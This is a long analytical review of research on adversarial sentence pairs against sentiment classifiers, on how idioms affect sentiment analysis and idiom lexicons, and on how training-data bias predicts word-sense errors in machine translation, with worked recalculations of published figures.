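The team chose the words using Q-learning, a form of trial-and-error learning in which a program estimates how much reward each possible action will bring. The program decides whether to remove or keep the first word of a review sentence, then continues with what is left of the sentence, for at most 100 rounds. A small neural network makes the estimates from the word vectors. At the start of training, the program acts at random 30% of the time so that it also tries unpromising removals.

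The practice target is the team's own CNN, trained on sentences. The reward is the increase in the CNN's loss minus a penalty for the number of words removed. The program uses only the CNN's prediction and loss, so the method would work on any classifier that reports probabilities.

The team set the penalty α to 2, which is high. If the penalty applies to each removed word, removing a word is worthwhile only when it raises the loss by more than 2. The probability of the correct label must then fall by a factor of more than e² (about 7.4), for example from 95% to below 13%. Removing two words is worthwhile only if the probability falls from 95% to below 2%. The penalty therefore discourages removing more than one word, and trying every word in turn would be a much simpler way to find the best single removal in a 20-word sentence. Li and colleagues report no comparison with this method, so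 it is unclear what Q-learning adds.

The paper's value of 0.01 for γ also looks odd. In Q-learning, γ normally stands for the discount factor, the weight of a reward that arrives one step later. If γ has that meaning here, decisions about the early words would get almost no credit for the reward, which comes at the end of the game.

### Finding replacements

For each chosen word, the program looked up synonyms in WordNet, an electronic dictionary that groups words by meaning, and took part of speech into account. It then checked whether each synonym reduced the CNN's loss, presumably for the wrong label. The team also looked for antonyms that change the correct label but not the classifier's prediction.

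A rare synonym can also fool a classifier because the word is unfamiliar, rather than because the classifier has mistaken one sense for another. Li and colleagues note that n-gram systems are very sensitive to unknown words. If "good" is replaced by a synonym that never occurred in training, the classifier loses its evidence of praise, and the new word provides none.

The team then discarded every pair with a loss difference below 1, because it expected such weak attacks to fail against other classifiers. The filter's strictness depends on which label's loss it uses, which the paper does not specify. Suppose substituting a synonym leaves the correct label unchanged. If the loss for that label rises by at least 1, the label's probability can't be higher than 37%, so the CNN must be wrong. If instead the loss for the wrong label falls by 1, that label's probability may have risen only from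 5% to 14%, and the CNN is still right.

The team did the last step by hand, removing garbled sentences, correcting small grammatical errors such as a missing "a", and throwing out sentences with a wrong or unclear label. One type of failure was a sentence that is grammatical but contradictory unless the writer is being ironic, such as "I don't like this lovely movie".

### 42 pairs from 521 sentences

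Only 42 pairs remained from 521 source sentences, or 8%, and Li and colleagues write that they can't really call the automatic approach a success. They don't report how many pairs the loss filter removed and how many the human readers rejected.

The surviving pairs worked well against the practice target but did less damage to the classifiers that the program had never practised on:

| Classifier | Broken pairs out of 42 | Break rate per pair |
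|---|---|---|
| Sentence-trained CNN (practice target) | 33 | 79% |
| Tensor network | 23 | 55% |
| Strawman | 19 | 45% |
| Phrase-trained CNN | 19 | 45% |
| DCNN | 18 | 43% |
| Bag-of-ngrams | 17 | 40% |

The phrase-trained CNN differs from the practice target only in its training data, yet the pairs transferred to it no better than to Strawman. The program had mostly found weaknesses specific to one trained network. This fits the team's suspicion that its sentence-trained network had overfitted, meaning that it had learned chance patterns in the training data. Li and colleagues give phrases like "the performance is" and the names of people and places as examples.

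The hand-written pairs from Utrecht and Ohio State broke the sentence-trained CNN about 79% of the time, as did the Melbourne pairs, although only the Melbourne program could query that network. The hand-written pairs broke the other five classifiers 73% and 71% of the time, compared with 46% for the Melbourne pairs.

Even the 46% needs to be compared with the rate that random errors would produce. Li and colleagues point out that their break rate is higher than the error rate on the original test set, but a pair gives a classifier two chances to make a mistake. The classifiers' average F1 on Melbourne's original sentences was 0.75, which suggests that they got roughly a quarter of them wrong. A classifier that errs on a random quarter of all sentences gets exactly one sentence right in 2 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 37.5% of pairs, or about 16 out of 42, regardless of the edits. The five other classifiers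 broke on 17 to 23 pairs. This is only a rough comparison because errors aren't random, but the same calculation for Utrecht gives 27%, far below the 73% break rate for its pairs.

The paper also takes the low F1 of 0.75 as a sign that the method generates difficult sentences. But that score is for the original sentences, which film reviewers wrote, so it suggests that the program and its filters tended to select sentences that were already hard.

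### "Unexpected delight" and "thrill"

Ettinger and colleagues printed two of the Melbourne pairs with every classifier's predictions. In one pair, the original sentence calls a film "exactly the kind of unexpected delight one hopes for", and the edited version replaces "unexpected delight" with "thrill" and stays positive. The other edit reorders the words in a sentence saying that something doesn't "get any more meaty and muscular", which turns praise into criticism.

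| | "unexpected delight" | "thrill" | "meaty", original | "meaty", reordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakers' label | + | + | + | − |
| Strawman | + | − | − | − |
| Phrase-trained CNN | + | + | + | + |
| Bag-of-ngrams | − | − | − | + |
| Sentence-trained CNN | + | + | − | − |
| DCNN | + | + | − | − |
| Tensor network | + | neutral | − | neutral |

The "thrill" pair broke Strawman. It also broke the tensor network, because "neutral" counted as an error. Ettinger and colleagues found Strawman's failure interesting because one would expect "thrill" to count as positive. The rest of the sentence is the likeliest cause. Bag-of-ngrams labelled even the original negative, despite "delight", so the remaining words may lean negative for systems of this kind, and Strawman may have needed both "unexpected" and "delight" to outweigh them. "Thrill" is ordinary praise here, so the pair is a poor test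 of how systems handle words with several senses.

The practice target labelled both "thrill" sentences correctly, which rules out the strict reading of the loss filter unless the team later changed the sentence or the network. The reordered pair did break the practice target, but only because the network got the original wrong. It labelled both versions negative, which was correct only for the edited one. Neither pair shows an edit turning one of the network's correct predictions into an error. Ettinger and colleagues picked these examples because the classifiers performed differently on them, so the other 40 pairs may not follow the same pattern.

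Reordering is also not among the steps Li and colleagues describe, and it makes the result harder to interpret. Ettinger and colleagues remark that such a diffuse change makes it unclear what caused a break.

### "If you love to waste your time"

Li and colleagues examined the pairs that had broken classifiers and found that mixing words of opposite polarity was effective against most systems. Their example is "if you love to waste your time". "Love" is positive by itself and "waste" is negative, but the phrase as a whole is about wasting time. The paper does not include the full sentence or the predictions for it.

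"Love" has its usual sense in this phrase, and the phrase isn't an idiom. The difficulty is in how the words combine. Replacing "love" with "hate" in "see it if you love to waste your time" turns an insult into a recommendation of the film, so the correct label changes from negative to positive even though a negative word has replaced a positive one. A classifier that adds up word weights gets the direction of this change wrong, even if its weights for "love" and "hate" are sensible.

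### The claim about "rock"

Li and colleagues then suggest attacking words and phrases that can be either positive or negative, which they call a "potentially effective approach". Their example is "rock", which they say occurs "predominantly in positive-sentiment contexts", where it refers to jewels or to strong, reliable people. Because of this bias in the training set, systems are likely to learn that "rock" is exclusively positive. If a sentence contains the negative idiom "on the rocks", the systems "might still predict the idiom as having positive sentiment".

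The "rock" example is a hypothesis, and the paper gives no word counts, test sentence or prediction for it. The finding about opposite polarities, by contrast, comes from pairs that made classifiers fail. The program was also unlikely to produce the example by replacing "rock", since "on the rocks" is neither a synonym nor an antonym of "rock".

The hypothesis has three steps: "rock" is mostly positive in the training data, classifiers learn this, and the positive association carries over to "on the rocks". Each step can fail separately.

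### "Rock" in film reviews

Film reviewers use "rock" for more than jewels and reliable people. In the first sentence of the Stanford treebank's training data, a reviewer predicts that "The Rock", the wrestler turned actor Dwayne Johnson, will be the new Conan. The reviews behind the treebank also include "Spiderman rocks" and a description of the crime film *Narc* as "a rock-solid little genre picture". All three are positive, but for different reasons. Other uses include rock music and film titles such as *The Rock*.

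The meaning of a skew would depend on its cause. "Spiderman rocks" is positive because of what the verb means. If reviewers happen to like films with The Rock, that association is an accident of the sample, like Eisenstein's "pizza", and would disappear if he made a few bad films. Li and colleagues suspected that their sentence-trained network had learned this kind of association with a name.

To tell whether the word is skewed, we need to count the negative sentences that contain it as well as the three positive ones. Potts, in *Supervised sentiment analysis*, a set of Stanford lecture slides, counts 3,610 positive and 3,310 negative training sentences in the treebank, so a word with no lean would appear in positive sentences 52% of the time. By the z statistic of Gardner and colleagues, a word that appears only in positive sentences needs at least 28 occurrences to reach a threshold of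 5 against this baseline. Many words in such a small collection are too rare to pass that test, however one-sided they are. A classifier can still learn a lean from two or three sentences, even if the lean isn't statistically significant.

Classifiers trained on the treebank's phrases get extra information. In a course notebook, Potts prints the full tree for the sentence about The Rock. The whole sentence is labeled "somewhat positive", but "Rock" and "The Rock" are both labeled neutral. A network trained on all the labels, such as the tensor network, therefore gets direct evidence that "Rock" is neutral here. The Melbourne team dropped neutral phrases before training its phrase-trained CNN, so that network's training data lacked those two labels. The data did include positive phrases from the same sentence that don't contain "Rock", which should help the network attribute the praise to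 other words. The sentence-trained CNN had only the positive label for the whole sentence, so of the three networks, it is the one for which the hypothesis is most likely to hold.

Ettinger and colleagues released the contest's test pairs and source sentences, but neither their paper nor the Melbourne paper reports how often "rock" or "rocks" occurs in them.

### From "rock" to "on the rocks"

Even if "rock" is skewed, the idiom contains a different word, "rocks". A plain n-gram classifier treats the two as separate features, so what it learns about "rock" from "The Rock" doesn't affect "on the rocks" unless the program strips word endings first. In a neural network that starts from pre-trained vectors, some of the skew can carry over because the vectors for "rock" and "rocks" are similar.

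A classifier may also have stored the idiom as a unit. Bag-of-ngrams and the CNNs can process all three words together. Strawman processes at most two, but "the rocks" could work almost as well, because it doesn't occur in "this film rocks". Li and colleagues observed that their CNNs handled words and short phrases fairly well but had more trouble with long-distance connections and with changes such as "more than" to "less than". An idiom of three neighbouring words should therefore be among the easier things to learn, if it occurs in the training data.

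The invented Naive Bayes example shows how much this matters. It again uses the sentence "After twenty tedious minutes the plot is on the rocks" and the same counts for "tedious", and the calculation adds one to each count. For simplicity, the table leaves out two-word features, and "on the rocks" never occurs in a positive sentence.

| Training data | Probability of positive |
|---|---|
| "rocks" in 45 positive and 5 negative sentences, idiom not stored | 72% |
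| "rock" has those counts and "rocks" never occurs | 25% |
| "rocks" as in the top row, with "on the rocks" in 1 of the 5 negative sentences | 56% |
| the same, with "on the rocks" in 2 of the 5 | 46% |
| the same, with "on the rocks" in 4 of the 5 | 34% |

If only "rock" is skewed, the predicted error doesn't happen, since "tedious" determines the label. If "rocks" is skewed, one earlier example of the idiom is not quite enough to correct the label, but two are. The error Li and colleagues predict therefore requires a skew in "rocks" and at most one earlier example of the idiom. Both conditions are plausible with a data set as small as the treebank, but much less so for a model trained on a large part of the web.

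An error can also appear without any skew. Without its first part, the sentence reads "the plot is on the rocks". If the classifier has never seen "rocks" and the other words have no weight, it can rely only on the share of positive sentences in the training data, which is 52% in the treebank. It will answer "positive", as the hypothesis predicts, although it has learned nothing about the word. To attribute the error to "rocks", a tester has to show that the classifier gives a different answer when a neutral expression replaces it.

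### Ice and troubled marriages

"On the rocks" can also mean "served with ice", as when a reviewer writes that the lead actor is "as cool as bourbon on the rocks". Assuming again that the other words have no weight, the classifier that knows only the skewed word "rocks" gives this sentence an 88% probability of being positive. The label is correct, but it comes from the skewed weight of "rocks" rather than the meaning of the phrase. If the classifier has also learned both "on the rocks" and "the rocks" as negative from four complaints, the probability drops to 23%, and it mislabels the compliment as negative. Learning the idiom as a fixed negative unit therefore corrects the earlier sentence but causes an error in this one. To classify both correctly, the classifier has to use context, such as the word "bourbon".

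For the contest, even the "in trouble" meaning would not have guaranteed a negative label. The University of Maryland instructions define the task as deciding whether a sentence is positive or negative toward the film. "A couple whose marriage is on the rocks" describes a plot, and many good films are about such couples. If a breaker used the phrase that way in a favourable review, the correct label would stay positive, and a classifier that ignored the idiom would pass. A contest pair would have needed a sentence in which the film itself, or perhaps the director's career, was on the rocks.

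## Idioms among the sentences that sentiment classifiers get wrong

Li and colleagues predicted that idioms would mislead sentiment classifiers but did not test the prediction. Two years later, in *Sentiment analysis is not solved! Assessing and probing sentiment classification*, Barnes, Øvrelid and Velldal (2019) collected sentences that classifiers had got wrong and looked for features that might explain the errors. Idioms were among the most common features they found.

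### Errors that four classifiers shared

Barnes and colleagues trained four classifiers separately on each of six collections of English sentences, which covered news, hotel reviews, product reviews, tweets, other short online posts and the film reviews of the Stanford treebank. The classifiers were a linear bag-of-words classifier; a BiLSTM, which reads a sentence word by word in both directions and starts from one fixed vector per word; a network built on ELMo, an early model whose word vectors depend on the sentence; and BERT. BERT did best on all six collections, with accuracies from 53% on the treebank to 84% on the hotel reviews. The treebank figure is low because the task had five classes instead of two.

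Judging by the published counts, all four classifiers got the same 1,113 test sentences wrong. About a quarter of these (277) were labeled incorrectly in the data. Removing them left 836 sentences, or 11.7% of all test sentences. The researchers then marked each remaining sentence for features such as negation, sarcasm, unusual spelling and idioms. A sentence could have more than one.

They found idioms in 132 sentences. Mixed praise and criticism (185) and unusual spellings and hashtags (180) were more common, while negation (97) and sarcasm (58) were less common. The 132 probably include some of the mislabelled sentences, because the same table also counts those. Percentages elsewhere in the paper are consistent with a total of 117 idiom sentences among the 836 (14%).

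The examples include "They're on a roll", "I'm pulling my hair out", "It was spot on" and "It's a bit hit-or-miss". Words like "roll", "hair" and "spot" are neither praise nor criticism, so they give a classifier that hasn't learned the idiom almost no information about the sentiment. Errors on these sentences are therefore better evidence of unlearned idioms than of words skewed towards one sentiment.

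Barnes and colleagues attribute the errors to the rarity of individual idioms. Even a fairly large training set seldom contains the same idiom more than once, so a classifier is unlikely to learn it from labelled sentences. They did not count how often the idioms in the difficult sentences occurred in the training data, but an earlier study supports their explanation. In *The role of idioms in sentiment analysis* (2015), Williams, Bannister and colleagues searched several collections of text for 580 idioms that express emotion. In 10,662 snippets of film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes, they found only 44 of these idioms, with 75 occurrences in total. "Guilty pleasure" and "fall flat" were among the most frequent.

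The rarity of idioms in labelled data is a weaker explanation for BERT's errors, because BERT may have processed "on a roll" many times in unlabelled text before it was trained on any of the six collections. It could still misclassify such sentences if it had not learned what the idiom means, or if fine-tuning on a few thousand sentences had not taught it to use that meaning when classifying sentiment.

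### No error rate for idioms

The figure of 132 does not show whether idioms are especially hard for the classifiers, because Barnes and colleagues did not count the idioms in the sentences that the classifiers got right.

The conclusion depends on how many of the roughly 7,160 sentences in the six test sets contain an idiom, and that number is missing. If 14% do, or about 1,000 sentences, the 117 shared errors give an error rate of 11.7%, the same as for the test sentences in general, and idioms make no difference. If only 5% do, or about 358 sentences, the rate is 33% and idioms are a serious problem.

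The frequencies from Williams and colleagues cannot fill the gap. Their 580 idioms occurred in about 0.7% of the film-review snippets. At that rate, only about 50 of the 7,160 test sentences would contain one. Barnes and colleagues found more than twice as many among the errors alone, so they must have counted many expressions that are not on the list from Williams and colleagues.

Barnes and colleagues did make this comparison for negation, using sentences that the classifiers had labelled correctly and others that they had labelled incorrectly. The distance between the negation and the word it affected was nearly the same in both groups, 2.5 words against 2.7. But in 80% of the correct sentences, the negation did not affect the expression that carried the sentiment, compared with 25% of the incorrect ones. The classifiers had apparently learned to ignore most negations, which works when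 the negation does not affect the sentiment. A similar comparison for idioms might have shown, for example, that classifiers succeed when another word in the sentence has the same polarity as the idiom.

Finding an idiom in a misclassified sentence doesn't prove that the idiom caused the error. The annotators marked an average of 1.6 possible causes per sentence, so many sentences had more than one. A sarcastic tweet with a misspelled idiom would be marked for sarcasm, misspelling and idiom. Testing a minimal pair such as "They're on a roll" and "They're doing well" could separate the idiom's effect from the others.

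Some of the errors may also be minor. The hotel and film reviews have separate labels for strong praise and strong criticism, and 198 of the 836 sentences have one of these labels. A classifier that called "It was spot on" positive instead of strongly positive would count as wrong, although the same answer would be correct on a test with only two labels.

### BERT with phrase labels

Barnes and colleagues used the 836 sentences to examine one more classifier. They had trained the original BERT on 8,544 whole sentences from the treebank, and they now trained a second version on 155,019 of the treebank's labelled phrases. Its accuracy on the treebank's test set rose from 53.0% to 55.1%. On the difficult sentences, the gain was larger:

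| | Trained on sentences | Trained on phrases |
|---|---|---|
| All 836 sentences | 23.0% | 31.1% |
| Sentences with idioms | 13.7% | 23.1% |
| Sentences with negation | 23.9% | 38.6% |

For idioms, the percentages correspond to 16 and 27 correct answers out of 117. The comparison favours the new version because the researchers selected sentences that the original classifiers got wrong. Of the 836 sentences, 361 come from the treebank, and the sentence-trained BERT scores zero on those by construction, as a footnote in the paper explains. Any retrained version would probably get a few of them right, even without learning anything about idioms. It is still plausible that phrase labels help, since a label on "on a roll" teaches a classifier more about the idiom than a label on a long sentence that contains it.

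Barnes and colleagues conclude that phrase labels mainly help with negation and with words that strengthen or weaken others, such as "really" or "kind of". For idioms, they recommend adding information from outside the training data.

### Lists of idioms with a polarity

Williams and colleagues had already built such a resource, now known as IDIOMENT. They took its 580 idioms from a website for learners of English, choosing themes connected with emotion, such as anger, enthusiasm, and success or failure. Five people labelled each idiom after reading its definition. The researchers then grouped the labels into positive, negative and other, and recorded the share of each. "Wear one's heart on one's sleeve", for example, was 20% positive, 0% negative and 80% other.

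Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement between annotators as 1 minus the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement expected by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For the idioms on their own, alpha was 1 − 0.205/0.606 = 0.66. Annotators agreed much less when they labelled 2,521 sentences from the British National Corpus that contained these idioms, with an alpha of 1 − 0.414/0.643 = 0.36.

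*SLIDE*, a lexicon from 2018, is much larger. Jochim, Bonin and colleagues chose the 5,000 idioms from the online dictionary Wiktionary that were most frequent in a corpus of about 200 million documents. Ten paid online workers labelled each idiom with its dictionary entry in front of them. The majority labels were 946 positive, 1,108 negative and 2,945 neutral, with one idiom marked as inappropriate.

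An expert labelled 400 of the same idioms, and agreement with the majority labels was 0.55 on Fleiss' kappa, a similar measure that also corrects for chance. Agreement rose to 0.74 for idioms on which at least 80% of the workers agreed. The lexicon includes the distribution of votes, so users can leave out disputed cases such as "live on the edge", which got two positive, three negative and five neutral votes.

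In *Confirming the Non-compositionality of Idioms for Sentiment Analysis*, Hwang and Hidey (2019) compared the sentiment of the individual words in idioms with the idioms' labels in SLIDE and found no discernible relation. A classifier that adds up word weights therefore can't be expected to get the polarity of an unknown idiom right.

The largest of these collections is EmoIdiome, from *DualCoTs* (Niu, Tan and colleagues, 2024). It has 7,828 idioms labelled with a polarity, 4,974 English and 2,854 Chinese. It mostly combines existing labels. The English ones come from IDIOMENT and SLIDE, and the Chinese ones from an existing Chinese lexicon of emotions. EmoIdiome also has about 741,000 example sentences, but nearly nine in ten are Chinese, and none has its own polarity label.

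Niu and colleagues used the collection to test whether language models could label new idioms automatically. They asked a model for example sentences and the idiom's origin, then took a vote over ten answers. With GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, this method reached 80% accuracy on the idioms from Williams and colleagues but only 60% on the English test idioms in EmoIdiome. Telling the model only that the phrase was an idiom gave 71% on the EmoIdiome idioms. The researchers suspect that asking for an origin doesn't help with everyday phrases such as "come in", which have no clear one. Since 59% of the idioms in SLIDE are neutral, a program that always answers "neutral" would probably score about as well on the English test idioms as the more elaborate method.

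Two people also checked the method's predictions for 50 unlabelled idioms in each language. They agreed with each other on 86% of the English idioms and 82% of the Chinese ones. These percentages apply to the 100 checked predictions, not to the 7,828 labels in the collection.

### Adding idioms to a classifier

Williams and colleagues tested whether their list could correct existing classifiers. They wrote a pattern for each idiom to match variants such as "wore her heart on her sleeve", and added the idiom's three percentages to the output of a standard sentiment program. They then trained a second classifier to predict the label from these numbers.

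Annotators' labels for idioms can help with sentences such as "The party is over". SentiStrength, a program that works from a list of word polarities, gives "party" +1 and "over" −1, so the result is 0. All five annotators had labelled the idiom negative, so the second classifier also receives the values 0, 100 and 0 for positive, negative and other. If the program detects a negation, as in "The party is not over yet", it swaps the positive and negative values.

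Adding idiom information raised SentiStrength's accuracy from 44.6% to 64.2% on 500 test sentences with three possible labels. It raised the accuracy of Stanford CoreNLP, whose sentiment program uses the recursive networks of Socher and colleagues, from 46.0% to 61.0%. Most of the improvement came from positive sentences. Without the idiom information, SentiStrength recognised only 40 of the 138 positive sentences and labelled 62 of them "other", as one would expect if it found no familiar word of praise. With it, SentiStrength recognised 102.

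The comparison, however, exaggerates the effect of the idioms. The second classifier had trained on 2,021 sentences from the same corpus, while SentiStrength and CoreNLP had no such training. A program that always answered "negative" would have classified 47.6% of the test sentences correctly, more than either of the original systems. Some of the improvement may come from learning how common each label was.

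Because writing patterns and collecting labels by hand is slow, a follow-up system described by Spasic (2017) derives both the patterns and the polarities automatically from idiom dictionaries. This automatic version improved on the two original systems by an average of 8 percentage points, compared with 17 for the handmade version. Williams's thesis, *Pushing the Envelope of Sentiment Analysis Beyond Words and Polarities* (2017), gives the automatic version's gains over the two systems as 7 and 9 points.

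The automatic resources replaced the handmade ones in the same system, so both versions should have benefited equally from training on the corpus. If the automatic idiom information did not make the results worse, training alone can account for at most 8 of the 17 points, and the handmade idiom information added at least 9, which is still a large effect.

The effect is large only on sentences selected for their idioms, though. To estimate the effect on overall accuracy, Williams and colleagues suggest multiplying the gain by the share of sentences that contain an idiom. They measured a share of 0.7% in film-review snippets, so a gain of 20 points would raise overall accuracy by 0.14 points, or 14 sentences in 10,000. The true figure would be higher because their list covers only some idioms, but a developer who looks only at overall accuracy has little reason to fix the problem.

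### The same words, read literally

A lexicon with one polarity per idiom can help a classifier, but it can't supply the correct labels for a test. In one sentence from the British National Corpus, a farmer's son has a title "already in the bag", meaning he had virtually won it. Another reads, "I looked in the bag, it was full of fish." A classifier that takes the polarity of "in the bag" from the lexicon labels both sentences positive. If the test labels also came from the lexicon, a classifier that correctly labeled the second sentence neutral would be marked wrong.

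Williams and colleagues deliberately kept sentences that use idioms literally in their corpus, so that their results would reflect the harm from false matches. Only about one match in 18 was wrong in the test sentences, so ignoring the difference between literal and figurative readings did little harm to their system's performance. The same shortcut would fail much more often in a test with equal numbers of literal and figurative sentences.

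Workers who labeled expressions for Jochim and colleagues' lexicon gave some common phrases the wrong polarity. The researchers asked them to choose the polarity an expression has in most contexts, figurative or not, because they assumed that users of the lexicon would not work out the meaning in each sentence. But the dictionary definitions drew the workers' attention to the figurative meaning. They labeled "make it" positive because it can mean "succeed", although it is neutral in most sentences.

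To see how common this was, Jochim and colleagues took the 300 most frequent idioms with a positive or negative label and found ten real contexts for each. Five people judged every context. For 103 of the idioms, including "play games" and "do in", most contexts were neither positive nor negative, so the label would usually be wrong in practice. The researchers say that the problem is much more common among very frequent phrases, so the rate for the whole lexicon is probably lower.

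An idiom's sentiment can also vary when it is used figuratively. More than a third of the Wiktionary idioms have several meanings, and even when an idiom has only one, its sentiment can depend on the sentence. Williams and colleagues give the example "His jaw dropped", since people's jaws drop at both good and bad surprises. They also mention "I didn't exactly jump for joy", where the negation reverses a positive idiom.

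Some idioms have the same polarity whether they are read literally or figuratively. Jochim and colleagues note that "fall apart" is negative for a chair as well as for a marriage. A classifier doesn't need to distinguish the two uses to label both correctly, so "fall apart" is a poor test of whether it can distinguish them.

### The data sets available in 2025

The most useful material for such a test would be sentences marked both as literal or figurative and as positive or negative. In *A Survey of Idiom Datasets for Psycholinguistic and Computational Research*, Flor, Liu and Feldman (2025) describe 53 data sets and do not report any that has both kinds of label. In English, VNC-Tokens, SemEval-2013 Task 5b and MAGPIE mark the reading, while IDIOMENT, SLIDE and IDEM mark polarity or emotion:

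| Data set | Size | What people labelled |
|---|---|---|
| VNC-Tokens | 53 idioms, almost 3,000 uses | literal or figurative reading |
| SemEval-2013 Task 5b | 85 idioms, 4,350 uses | literal or figurative reading |
| MAGPIE | 1,756 idioms, 56,622 uses | literal or figurative reading |
| IDIOMENT | 580 idioms, 2,521 sentences | polarity of idioms and sentences |
| SLIDE | 5,000 idioms, no sentences | polarity of idioms |
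| IDEM | 9,685 sentences | emotion in each sentence |

IDIOMENT comes closest. Its 500 test sentences have polarity labels, and Williams and colleagues had one person mark the literal and figurative uses in them to check the patterns used to match idioms. About one match in 18 was false, so the sentences probably contain only around 30 literal uses, too few to give most idioms more than one or two examples.

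The existing sets can be combined, but not easily. Flor and colleagues point out that in some the labels apply to phrases and in others to whole sentences, that the texts come from a narrow range of sources, and that no standard benchmark exists. A tester could take idioms with a clear polarity from SLIDE and look for their literal and figurative uses in MAGPIE, but people would still have to label the polarity of every sentence.

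Several of the sets in the survey include ratings, collected by psychologists, of how plausible an idiom's literal reading is. These ratings could help with the selection. "Break the ice" has an obvious literal use, but nobody can literally shoot a breeze, so searching for literal examples of "shoot the breeze" would waste time.

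## Predicting sense errors from training data: an experiment in machine translation

In the sentence "John met his wife in the hot spring of 1988", "spring" means the season. In 2020, Google Translate translated it into German as "Quelle", a water source, instead of "Frühling". When "hot" was removed, the translation was correct. In *Detecting Word Sense Disambiguation Biases in Machine Translation for Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attacks*, Emelin, Titov and Sennrich (2020) suspected that "hot spring" occurs with "Quelle" so often in the training data that this association outweighs the clue "of 1988".

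The "rock" hypothesis rests on a similar assumption, that a system learns a lopsided pattern and then misreads a word whose context is clear. Translation is a good test of this because the German word shows which sense the system chose.

### Sorting the training sentences by sense

Emelin and colleagues studied homographs, words with one spelling and several unrelated meanings. They chose 101 English nouns whose senses translate to different German nouns, including "spring", "bat", "plot" and "film", but not "rock". Because every sense is a noun, the system can't rely much on grammar to tell them apart. A test that compared "this film rocks" with "rocks on a beach" would lack this control, since the first "rocks" is a verb and the second is a noun.

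For each homograph, the researchers collected German translations from BabelNet, a multilingual dictionary, and grouped them into sense clusters, which they corrected by hand. "Spring" has three clusters: the season ("Frühling", "Frühjahr"), the water source ("Quelle", "Brunnen") and the metal device ("Feder").

They then took millions of English sentences with German translations and used a program to match each homograph with its German counterpart. If an English sentence contained "spring" and its translation contained "Feder", they put the English sentence in the device cluster. Human translators had in effect already marked the sense of every "spring", so the researchers didn't need to pay anyone to do it.

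They dropped sentences in which the German noun belonged to several clusters. "Fall", for example, can translate "case" meaning either a situation or a lawsuit, so it doesn't show which sense the translator had in mind.

The experiment used two collections of text. Film and television subtitles supplied 15 million training pairs, with about seven English words each. The other collection, which the paper calls the news domain although it includes parliamentary debates and web pages, supplied 4.9 million pairs with about 21 words each.

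### Measuring the pull of the context

Emelin and colleagues define an attractor for a sense of a homograph as any word that occurs in a sentence where the homograph has that sense. In the subtitles, the most frequent attractors for "spring" include "summer" and "winter" for the season, "hot" and "water" for the water source, and "like", "back" and "thing" for the device. The last three are just common words. The list doesn't include "the" or "of", so the researchers presumably left out such function words, although their definition includes them.

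They measured an attractor's bias towards a sense in two ways. One is the raw count of training sentences in which the word and the sense occur together. The other is positive pointwise mutual information (PPMI), which compares this count with what one would expect if the word and the sense were unrelated. The paper prints it as

PPMI(w, s) = max( P(w, s) / (P(w) · P(s)), 0 )

where w is the word, s is the sense and P is a share of the training pairs. This formula lacks a logarithm. The usual definition takes the logarithm of the ratio, which is negative when the word and the sense occur together less often than expected, and the maximum then replaces the negative value with zero. A ratio of two probabilities is never negative, so in the printed version the maximum has no effect. The paper doesn't settle whether the researchers' program had the same omission.

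A sentence's bias towards a sense is the average of its words' biases towards that sense, counting words that never occurred with the sense as zero. The final measure is the sentence's highest bias towards any wrong sense minus its bias towards the right one, and a positive difference predicts an error.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the training data contain 1,000 sentences with "spring":

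| | Season | Water source | Device |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sentences with "spring" | 500 | 300 | 200 |
| Also containing "hot" | 40 | 150 | 10 |
| Also containing "1988" | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Also containing "wife" | 10 | 5 | 5 |

The sentence about John has ten words, and all but three count as zero. By raw count, the bias towards the season is (40 + 20 + 10)/10 = 7.0, and the bias towards the water source is (150 + 0 + 5)/10 = 15.5. For PPMI, the ratio for "hot" and the water source is 0.15/(0.2 · 0.3) = 2.5, and the other ratios are calculated the same way.

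| Measure | Season | Water source | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw count | 7.0 | 15.5 | +8.5 |
| PPMI as printed | 0.340 | 0.333 | −0.007 |
| PPMI with a base-2 logarithm | 0.100 | 0.132 | +0.032 |

The raw count predicts the error that Google Translate made. Without "hot", the raw difference drops to −2.8 and the prediction becomes "season", again matching the actual translation. The two versions of PPMI give different predictions for the full sentence, so the missing logarithm can change the prediction, at least in close cases. The paper's main results use raw counts, so this doesn't affect them.

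### Bias and errors in ordinary sentences

The researchers trained three translation systems on each kind of text: a Transformer, a convolutional network and an LSTM, which reads a sentence word by word. They tested the systems on sentences that were not in the training data and had at least ten words or punctuation marks. They counted a translation as an error if its German noun came from a different cluster than the noun in the human translation.

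They used the rank-biserial correlation to test whether bias predicted errors. Across all pairs of one wrongly translated and one correctly translated sentence, the correlation is the share in which the wrongly translated sentence has the higher bias, minus the share in which it has the lower bias. It is 1 if the wrongly translated sentence always has the higher bias, and 0 if it has the higher bias as often as the lower.

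| Measure | Raw count | PPMI |
|---|---|---|
| Bias towards the right sense | −0.47 to −0.66 | −0.50 to −0.70 |
| Bias towards the strongest wrong sense | 0.33 to 0.42 | 0.47 to 0.60 |
| Difference between the two | 0.69 to 0.73 | 0.63 to 0.71 |

Ignoring ties, a correlation of 0.73 means that the wrongly translated sentence had the higher bias in about 87% of combinations, and 0.63 means about 82%. For comparison, sentence length had almost no correlation with errors (at most 0.02).

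Weak support for the right sense predicted errors better than strong support for a wrong one did, for all six systems and with both measures. Misleading neighbours, such as "hot" in "hot spring", are therefore only part of the explanation. Many errors seem to occur in sentences whose context words seldom appear with the right sense in the training data.

Emelin and colleagues then selected the 3,000 test sentences with the largest raw-count difference for each kind of text, and another 3,000 at random. The error rate was up to 6.1 times as high on the biased sentences as on the random ones, so the statistics identify risky sentences well. Accuracy on random sentences reached 96%. The Transformer, the best system, still chose the right sense in 77% to 82% of the biased sentences, which suggests that it uses more of the context than the statistics capture.

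### Rare senses

Sense frequency is a simpler cause of some of the extra errors. Translation systems do worse on senses that are rare in their training data, and raw counts favour common senses. If "spring" means the season five times as often as the device, a neutral word like "thing" will also occur with the season sense about five times as often. A sentence about a metal spring then gets a high bias towards the season almost regardless of its other words.

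To check this, the researchers selected another 3,000 sentences with the rarest senses. The two selections overlapped by 72.6% for subtitles and 64.4% for news, so selecting by rarity would have missed about 820 of the biased subtitle sentences and 1,070 of the biased news sentences. The paper gives no separate error rates for these sentences, although comparing them would have been the most direct way to separate the two causes.

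PPMI divides by how common each sense is and still gave correlations of 0.63 to 0.71, so rarity is probably not the full explanation, though this evidence is indirect. PPMI also corrects for rarity only partly, because a rare sense has so few training sentences that many ordinary words never occur with it and score zero.

### Adding one adjective

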